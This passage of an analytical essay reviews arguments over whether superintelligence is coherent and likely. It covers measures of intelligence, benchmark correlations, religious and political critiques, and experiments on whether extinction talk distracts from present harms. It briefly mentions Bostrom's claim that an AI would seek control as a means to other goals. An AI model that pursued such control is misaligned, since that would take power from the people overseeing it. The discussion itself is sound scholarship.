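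Yudkowsky answered Chollet a few days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published. He quotes Chollet's essay passage by passage, and much of what he says applies to Kelly too.

### No single scale

Kelly criticizes Bostrom and others for drawing intelligence as a line, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. No existing measurement gives such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly therefore expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, most of them different from the human mind and none simply superior to it.

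The list of animals is good evidence that some pairs of minds cannot be ranked by intelligence, but it may still be possible to rank others. For example, a gorilla that becomes worse at every task after a brain injury is less intelligent than it was before.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Suppose someone lists every type of task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a score of 3.56. Someone else could choose different weights that are about as reasonable and get a very different score. They also point out that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs intelligence on its vertical axis, so without a scale, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. That is right, but Chalmers's second argument needs only a self-amplifying capacity such as programming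 ability, which people can measure on its own.

Kelly had also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and found none. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so he expected the levels to arrive at a steady rate. If he is right, progress is exponential when measured by computation but steady when measured by levels of ability. This supports Kelly's complaint about scales, although it doesn't establish how much a new level would change the world.

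Kelly's other argument about scale is weaker. He writes that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably has a limit too, and that humans could already be at it. Yudkowsky answers this type of argument by pointing out that a finite limit can still be very high, as with the heat of a supernova. Kelly's own examples also weaken his argument, since squirrels and search engines already have better memories than people.

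### No general problem-solver

Chollet argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, the intelligence of a human, like that of an octopus, is specialised for the life of its own species.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but replies that "all possible problems" includes a huge number that never arise in the real world. His example is predicting coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, tails still has a 50 percent chance after a thousand heads in a row, and no predictor can do better than guessing. In the real world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row is probably not fair, and a predictor that learns from past tosses does well.

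In that world, some predictors are more general than others. One that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This chance starts at one half and rises to 5/6 after four heads. After a couple of hundred tosses of the 73 percent coin, Laplace's rule does about as well as the fixed predictor, and it can also learn any other bias.

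But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule learns only that a third of them are heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. It is a theoretical method that can learn any pattern a short program could produce, though no real computer can run it.

This is a convincing answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, because a method can be general enough if it works on a wide range of the problems that actually come up. However, the order is only rough, and even with this one kind of problem, the more general predictor is not always better. People watching a fair coin often see patterns that aren't there, and Laplace's rule makes that mistake much less often.

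Kelly reaches the same conclusion as Chollet by arguing from engineering. He compares a "do everything" mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well, and expects such a mind to lose to specialised ones. He adds that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person does.

Anything with fixed resources faces trade-offs like these, but a general system can use specialised tools. An AI that can run a chess program can play chess as well as that program does. Yudkowsky makes a similar point using Keras, Chollet's own software. He argues that people who couldn't learn to move an octopus's arms directly could use Keras to train a program to move them. Kelly's argument therefore supports the view that narrow programs will need fewer resources for many jobs, but it gives little reason to think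 a general one is impossible.

### Body and culture

Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would learn to use the body or survive for long. He says that children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language when they return to civilisation. He also argues that if the brain mattered most, people with very high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, which they don't. He thinks that civilisation as a whole, with its books, tools and science, is what improves itself, and that a better brain would be only one more part of it.

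Kelly adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the nerves of the gut, so a mind made of silicon would think differently from ours. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) likewise cites work that treats intelligence as an evolved biological phenomenon rather than something that could run on any hardware. But a mind that thinks very differently from ours can still be very capable.

Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but sees no reason it must need a great deal. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. Children may need human company because human children have always had it, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it. An engineer could still design such a brain, just as engineers build with steel although no animal has steel bones.

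Yudkowsky replies to the point about high IQs that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his life is poor evidence about a machine with advantages of that size. Similarly, nobody could have inferred that humans would never build a rocket from the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees never did.

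The feral children are also a poor comparison for a machine, because developers can give it much of what people have written. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, started from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far better than any human player after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky uses this result repeatedly, and it refutes the general claim that a single system can't outdo what a whole culture has learned about a subject.

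But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can contain the whole game and play it as fast as the hardware allows. Kelly's best argument is about subjects where this is impossible. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell, he writes, and a simulation of one runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Yudkowsky makes some allowance for this, guessing that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up progress by only a factor of 50. So a mind does depend on its surroundings, but this limits how fast a better mind could get results, by an amount that varies a great deal between subjects.

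Yudkowsky hardly defends the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He says that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who would rather not call this a gap in intelligence can call it something else. His reply therefore doesn't refute the first of the three claims, though he would say that little depends on it.

### Legg and Hutter's single number

The most serious attempt to construct a scale is older than either essay. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions of intelligence, most of them from psychologists, and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

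Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. The formula treats it simply as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
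- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all its weighted rewards.

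E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. For example, someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. A formula with fourth powers fits these numbers and gives 58, but the correct answer on the test is 10 because it follows from a simpler rule.

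In easy cases the measure gives sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one environment, which has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions were rewarded, and usually repeats them, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do, but they suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Kelly and Chollet could fairly quote this to support their view that humans are specialists.

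The difficulty is that the choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze, and two agents, P and Q. If the shortest program for the game has 1 bit and the one for the maze has 3, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. P, which scores 0.9 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, gets a total of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475, and Q gets 0.35. If the program lengths are swapped, Q comes out well ahead.

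| Agent | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score if the game is simpler | Score if the maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.4625 |

The agents behave as before, and only the reference machine has changed. A program for a maze is short if the machine has a built-in command for drawing mazes, and longer if it doesn't. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two machines, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 2 bits, as in the example, multiplies or divides a weight by 4, and a change of 10 bits would multiply or divide it by about a thousand.

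Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. On other machines, AIXI scores almost zero. One of their constructions puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a particular rule of behaviour. An agent that follows the rule then scores highest, however stupid the rule is. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

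They consider these machines unnatural, and two ordinary machines might well produce the same ordering of a person and an earthworm. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program translate such a machine into some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes another fault that remains even when everyone uses the same machine. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Describing the problem of designing a vaccine or a better AI would presumably take far more, so an agent could become superhuman at both and hardly raise its score.

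Another problem is that no program can compute the score exactly. For this reason, Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), call building a practical test from it "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter showed that one can define a single number for intelligence, but they couldn't give a reason to prefer that number to the alternatives. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same problem about any set of weights.

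### Superiority without a scale

Bostrom's 2014 definition needs no weights because it doesn't require adding scores across domains. Suppose a third agent, R, scores 0.95 in the game and 0.85 in the maze. It beats P and Q in both, so its total is higher for any positive weights. Likewise, a machine that was better than everyone at physics, law, persuasion and everything else on some list would be superior however those domains were weighted.

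Kelly writes that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". This fairly clear forecast is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. He also admits that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero.

However, the list of domains has to leave something out. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent can be better than another in some and at least as good in the rest. Wherever two agents first behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the weaker agent's choice forever and gives the other agent nothing. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" is vague, but it rules out such contrived environments, and without some restriction of this kind nothing could count as superintelligent.

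Whether a machine counts as superintelligent also depends on how finely someone divides the list of domains. A machine that composes better than anyone might pass if music is one domain, but it may well fail a few if music is two hundred domains, one for each style and instrument. "Greatly exceeds" also requires a way to measure how far ahead the machine is in each domain. Chess ratings provide one, since they translate into chances of winning, but wisdom and diplomacy have no measure as clear.

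### What benchmark scores have in common

A domain-by-domain claim would be easier to support if strength in one ability tended to accompany strength in others. In people it does, to some extent. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common element g, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that this finding is compatible with people also having many separate abilities.

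AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) rank different models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

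In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch asked how many underlying quantities are needed to explain AI models' benchmark scores. It found one large component, a much smaller one that was borderline significant, and others no larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on the smaller component tend to be good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. Epoch named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

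The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common element into a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. This lets Epoch compare an old model tested on easy benchmarks with a new one tested on hard benchmarks.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are a convention, as they are for temperature. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, matches Epoch's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as a step from 115 to 130. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch describes the underlying method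 as "just an early attempt".

These correlations are evidence against Kelly's trade-offs. If ability at one kind of task came at the expense of others, the best programming models should tend to be worse at something else, and many correlations should be near zero or negative. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, the results would correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at all three. Among ten-year-olds, the best readers and the best jumpers might be different children. Epoch gives two benchmarks on which models of the same period differ despite high correlations over time: FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems,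 and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete.

Researchers also disagree about how many common factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another from 2023 that found one, and Epoch's, which found two. It attributes the disagreement to changes in which models are analysed and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent everything a mind can do.

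People are also hard to add to the scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The four-axis post adds several levels of human skill, but concedes that putting people and AI on one axis is "arguably quite objectionable" and tries four axes instead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", likely to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and to make surprising mistakes even where it is strong. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but a test that predicts other abilities in humans may not predict them in a machine. They also argue that a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence. One such failure would disqualify it under Good's definition.

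A common factor among models helps predict which model will do better on the next benchmark, but not whether any of them will do better than people. Suppose that on some task the models score between 1 and 5 percent, in exactly the order of their index values, while people score 95 percent. The rank correlation with the index is perfect, but even the best model is far worse than people at the task. To find out whether a machine surpasses people in virtually all domains, we would have to compare it with people in each of them, including work such as running a school or settling a strike, where it is hard to define a score.

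## Critics of the superlative language

Kelly's and Chollet's arguments concern what intelligence is. Other critics ask why people find the idea of superintelligence so attractive and how talk about it affects politics. Many of them compare the idea with religion, and some of the first to do so supported it.

### The comparison with religion

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, commented on Vinge's essay at Hanson's invitation in 1998. He placed it in a long tradition of thinking about "human transcendence". For most of history, he wrote, people hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline. In the twentieth century, some hoped to reach it through knowledge and skill, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power that would be too cheap to meter, and the belief that encrypting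 every internet message would make everyone free. He noticed that such hopes often came with a kind of contempt for contemporary society.

Brin then said that he himself thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would need to grow wiser fast to survive. That is a reason to want a singularity but not a reason to expect one, and Brin had just described this way of thinking in other people.

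Sandberg made a narrower complaint, about the version of the singularity in which people turn into something wholly unknowable. The science writer Damien Broderick, another contributor in 1998, quoted him as saying that many discussions of it stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything about the later world, as religious believers stop at "It is the Will of God". Sandberg also thought this version made people feel helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable. Someone who believes in the singularity can answer the first criticism by making some predictions, as Bostrom did.

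### Carrico's scheme

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the comparison into a general theory. His *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007) starts from the old theological problem that the attributes of an infinite God do not fit together. A being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. If it is also perfectly good, it is hard to explain why it doesn't prevent the terrible things it knows about.

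Carrico compares technological enthusiasts to a child who imagines God as an old man with a long beard in a stone chair. He thinks they similarly shrink omniscience to "superintelligence", omnipotence to "superlongevity" and omnibenevolence to "superabundance", and he calls this kind of talk "superlativity". In his view, each idea draws its passion from the divine attribute and whatever real content it has from an ordinary public matter. He argues that in the process the ordinary matter stops being something people work out together and becomes a private hope of rising above the human condition.

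In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) revised the scheme. He replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", which includes it, and described the ordinary matters more concretely.

| Divine attribute | Superlative idea | Worldly matter in 2007 | Worldly matter in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge: beliefs with good public grounds | Network security and user-friendly software |
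| Omnipotence | Superlongevity, later supercapacitation | Healthcare that informed people freely choose | Medical research and access to healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | The commonwealth | Administration of the general welfare |

Supercapacitation matches omnipotence better than long life does, since a person could live for a thousand years and have no power at all. The match for superintelligence got worse. Someone might exaggerate the growth of knowledge into an all-knowing machine, but it is hard to see how anyone would get there from user-friendly software. The scheme is useful for noticing a tone of voice, but the correspondences depend a good deal on who draws them up.

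In a piece for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Carrico listed his charges against superlativity. First, it is so unrealistic and sensational that it distorts what he considers urgent public deliberation about technology. Second, it worsens people's irrational fears and fantasies about their own power. Third, it lends itself to faith-based movements that are bad for their members and for democracy. He added that it suits people who already hold power, and that it shows in an extreme form what is wrong with ordinary talk about progress and development.

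The last charge interests Carrico most. He regards the "Singularitarians", who wait for a friendly or unfriendly "Robot God", as marginal and often silly, but he thinks respectable planners and advertisers share their assumptions without admitting it. For instance, they speak of "technology" as one thing that advances. Carrico replies that there are only particular technologies, some of which speed up while others stall or disappear, so it makes no sense to say that technology in general is accelerating. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, who has to combine many curves into one, but it does not affect Good's argument, which is about a single technology, machines that design machines.

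### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

If belief in superintelligence grew out of religious longing, or makes money for the people who spread it, that is a good reason to examine their claims, but it is not direct evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

Motive matters more when you can't check a claim by observation. If someone asks you to accept a date for the singularity on the strength of their judgement, it is relevant that they badly want it to happen in their lifetime. But when someone gives numbered premises, as Chalmers did, you can check them without considering the person's motives. Carrico's comparison should therefore lower a reader's trust in the confidence of enthusiasts, perhaps by a lot, but the reader's assessment of the written arguments should stay about the same.

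Carrico's theological puzzle doesn't apply to superintelligence either. A machine could both plan and predict far better than people without contradiction, even if nothing could be both omniscient and omnipotent. Carrico himself says that no technology could deliver literally infinite powers. Even Good's machine only has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which is far less than knowing everything.

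Carrico came closer to the factual question in his exchange with the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, who had written a defence of superlativity. Prisco assumed that nothing is supernatural and concluded that bodies and minds are machines, which engineers could in principle copy and improve. Carrico answered that this does not follow, because a machine is something that somebody devised, and science can study many things that nobody devised, such as organisms. Calling the body a machine, he said, implicitly assumes that someone could devise a better one.

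Carrico is right to object to Prisco calling the brain a machine. Chalmers also calls it a machine in his emulation argument, but he could drop the word, because he needs only the claim that people could simulate the brain closely enough. People simulate the weather every day, though nobody devised it. Whether a brain is much harder to simulate than the weather is a question for neuroscience, and Carrico points out that no scientific consensus supports Prisco's expectations.

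In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Lincoln Cannon (2009), a religious transhumanist, agrees with Carrico that superlativity is nonsensical and does practical harm, but denies that transhumanism depends on it. Carrico had suggested that without the superlatives transhumanism would amount to his own politics, a commitment to universal healthcare and free choice. Cannon thinks something else would remain, just as some theologies don't need infinite attributes because their gods make progress. He also treats the third charge as a compliment, writing that ideologies with a religious character move people who would otherwise do nothing and will probably outlast an ideology of "eloquent moderation".

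The first half of Cannon's answer also works for superintelligence, because someone can drop every "all" and "everything" and still expect machines that design machines better than people do. The second half doesn't help establish whether that expectation is true, because false beliefs can also move people and last a long time. Carrico was worried about this power over people.

Carrico's one argument from the record came in 2013, when he wrote that the champions of AI "have always only failed" when they expected it to arrive soon. This was fair as history. Good, for example, had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Carrico added that if the assumptions behind AI were as wrong as they seemed to him, faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand or abacuses.

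That comparison is out of date. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another critic of the hype, wrote in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that more data and computing power had delivered increasingly impressive systems, and that language models had stunned even experts. He doubted that the trend would last. Since then, AI has out-argued world champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. No machine is known to meet Good's definition, so the boldest forecasts remain unfulfilled, but it is no longer accurate, as it was in 2013, to say that AI's advocates have always failed.

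### The political critics

Carrico's successors write less about theology and more about money and influence. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of movements they call the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists are still widespread among people who build AGI, and that developers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

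A belief's ancestry is again weak evidence about the belief itself, but here it supports a claim about how the builders behave, which researchers could check by studying those builders. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a "presumably all-knowing system". This recommendation doesn't depend on the history. Summarizing their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) identifies the same problem, a system whose uses are "undefined".

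An engineer can test a lift because its purpose is known, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine that will do whatever anyone asks. The critics' recommendation therefore addresses a real difficulty. But the critics introduce the superlative themselves here, by describing the target as all-knowing. A system can be general, doing most jobs about as well as a person, without knowing everything.

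James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls talk about superintelligence an "apparatus of power" in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. He argues that by warning of catastrophe, these executives make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge amounts of capital, little regulation and the freedom to decide things among themselves. Meanwhile, he says, questions about biased algorithms or the surveillance of warehouse workers turn into philosophical puzzles about future minds.

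He also thinks the usual forecast, that AGI is always five to twenty years away, is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment now and far enough away to delay accountability.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that people set the talk of saving humanity aside as soon as it conflicted with the interests of capital. The episode shows that the board could not enforce its decision against the company's main funder and staff. It is less informative about whether anyone sincerely feared superintelligence, because people often fail to act on sincere beliefs when their jobs are at stake.

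Some of O'Sullivan's details are also wrong or out of date. He says Ulam recalled von Neumann speaking of machines improving their own design, but Ulam's sentence does not mention machines. O'Sullivan also describes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as if it were still in force, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

A larger problem is that his policy examples can also be used against his argument. He says that fear of superintelligence helps companies escape regulation, yet his evidence of that fear's influence is that it led governments to regulate the largest models. California's bill SB 1047 also fits his argument poorly. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Its supporters warned of catastrophe, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it before the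 governor vetoed it.

O'Sullivan says his conclusion does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He wants workers, local communities and citizens' assemblies to have a say in how people build and use AI. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could easily agree, since it would then matter even more who decides.

### A review of the literature, and a defender's reply

To assess the arguments themselves, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper.

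Many of the papers measure AI against people as if the two were rivals. A considerable share define dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness and tend to assume that machines will acquire them. AGI is "notoriously ill-defined" throughout. Many papers estimate dates and probabilities, but almost none discuss the chips, investment, data centres or politics that these futures would require. The three reviewers call some of the confidence "quasi-messianic" and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise.

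The finding about missing background conditions is useful, and it fits the objections about bottlenecks that economists and others raised in 1998. But the review shows that many published papers are poor, which doesn't make the claim they support false. The reviewers admit that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate and that their search covered none of these, so it missed Bostrom's 2014 book and most of Yudkowsky's work. They also write "many" or "almost no" papers in their summary of results, where a count would have told readers more.

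Bareis and colleagues also group together people who disagree about AI risk. They write that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, among others, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone. He and the people he ridicules both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they want opposite laws, so their shared vocabulary evidently does not determine their politics.

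Grba combines both approaches. He traces ideas about superintelligence to science fiction and religious longing, then argues that a program with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose". The second argument is relevant to the question because it is about the machines themselves, but it does not answer Bostrom's claim that a machine would seek control as a means to some other goal.

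In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers critics who dismiss the risk as fearmongering or religion. He starts from the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and suggested that such talk helps technology companies.

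Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Price suggests that people should want AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

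Someone could object that this rule would forbid almost anything, because one can always invent a big enough disaster. Price replies that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are much larger. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

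Price and Bareis and colleagues disagree about the use of numerical estimates of the risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers carry an "aura" of objectivity and turn authors into experts on something nobody can calculate. Price says that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert estimates because they have nothing better. Both points seem right. A median survey answer of 5% is an opinion, since nobody has observed how often civilisations that build human-level AI die out. But people who dismiss the risk are also relying on an estimate, a very low one, and have no better evidence for it.

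Price's rule is therefore a good argument against ignoring a warning just because it sounds like a religion. It doesn't establish that the risk is 5 percent, or that any particular law would reduce it. The same rule would also apply to a remedy's downsides and the ways it could go wrong.

### Does it distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan says that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise writes that fears of malicious superintelligence have "overshadowed" political and economic risks. Either claim could be true of voters' attention but not legislators', or vice versa.

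The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each person took part in only one experiment.

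The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Of these three ratings, the first experiment included only capability, and the second included only likelihood and impact.

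The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18. In the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they happened, whichever headlines they had read.

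One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

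They conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more careful claim than their paper's title. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

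The study doesn't show that much. Participants can rate two worries nine out of ten without choosing between them, but a legislature that spends its session on one bill has less time for another, and a foundation can't spend the same million twice. Similarly, when a newspaper editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased software, readers miss the second story. The study didn't test this kind of displacement, because its control group read no headlines at all. And a questionnaire given right after five headlines can't measure the effects of years of coverage.

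O'Shaughnessy cites the voluntary commitments that the leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed. The systems the companies were already selling were largely exempt. O'Shaughnessy also cites Altman's testimony to Congress that year, in which he proposed licences, but not for "what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

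This is closer to the distraction critics have in mind, because a company obtained milder treatment for its present products by discussing future ones. But nobody knows whether the White House would have obtained stricter rules for existing products, or no commitments at all, if no one had mentioned superintelligence. O'Sullivan's own examples include laws that deal with both kinds of risk. He grants that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms as well as those of future models, and that Biden's order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination.

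Settling the matter would require counting the hearings, staff and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after talk of extinction became common in 2023, and estimating what would have happened without that talk. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers do not stop caring about present harms, but the claim about governments remains plausible and unproven.

### The word in recent documents

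AI companies have used the word "superintelligence" in announcements since at least 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. The documents from 2025 and 2026 use it in very different ways.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the term in its old superlative sense, for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The demand for public buy-in is close to what O'Sullivan asks for, although he considers fear of superintelligence a threat to democratic control.

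"Essentially all" is as vague as Bostrom's "virtually all", and the vagueness causes more trouble in a ban than in a book. A regulator cannot wait for a laboratory to build a system and test it on essentially all cognitive tasks, because by then the laboratory would already have done what the ban forbids. A law would need an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which Biden's order used. The statement is only a few sentences long, so its signatories can reasonably leave that to legislators. However, the wording would also permit a machine that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else, and that machine might well design the one the signatories want to ban.

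Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not define superintelligence in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* of July 2025. He wrote that developing it was "now in sight" and described an assistant that knows its users well and helps them to reach their goals, create things and be better friends. An assistant could do all of this without being cleverer than a good human secretary. Nobody could tell from the letter whether Meta had succeeded or failed. This fits O'Sullivan's argument better than most of his own examples do, since Meta uses the word to promise a great deal without committing itself to anything that anyone could check.

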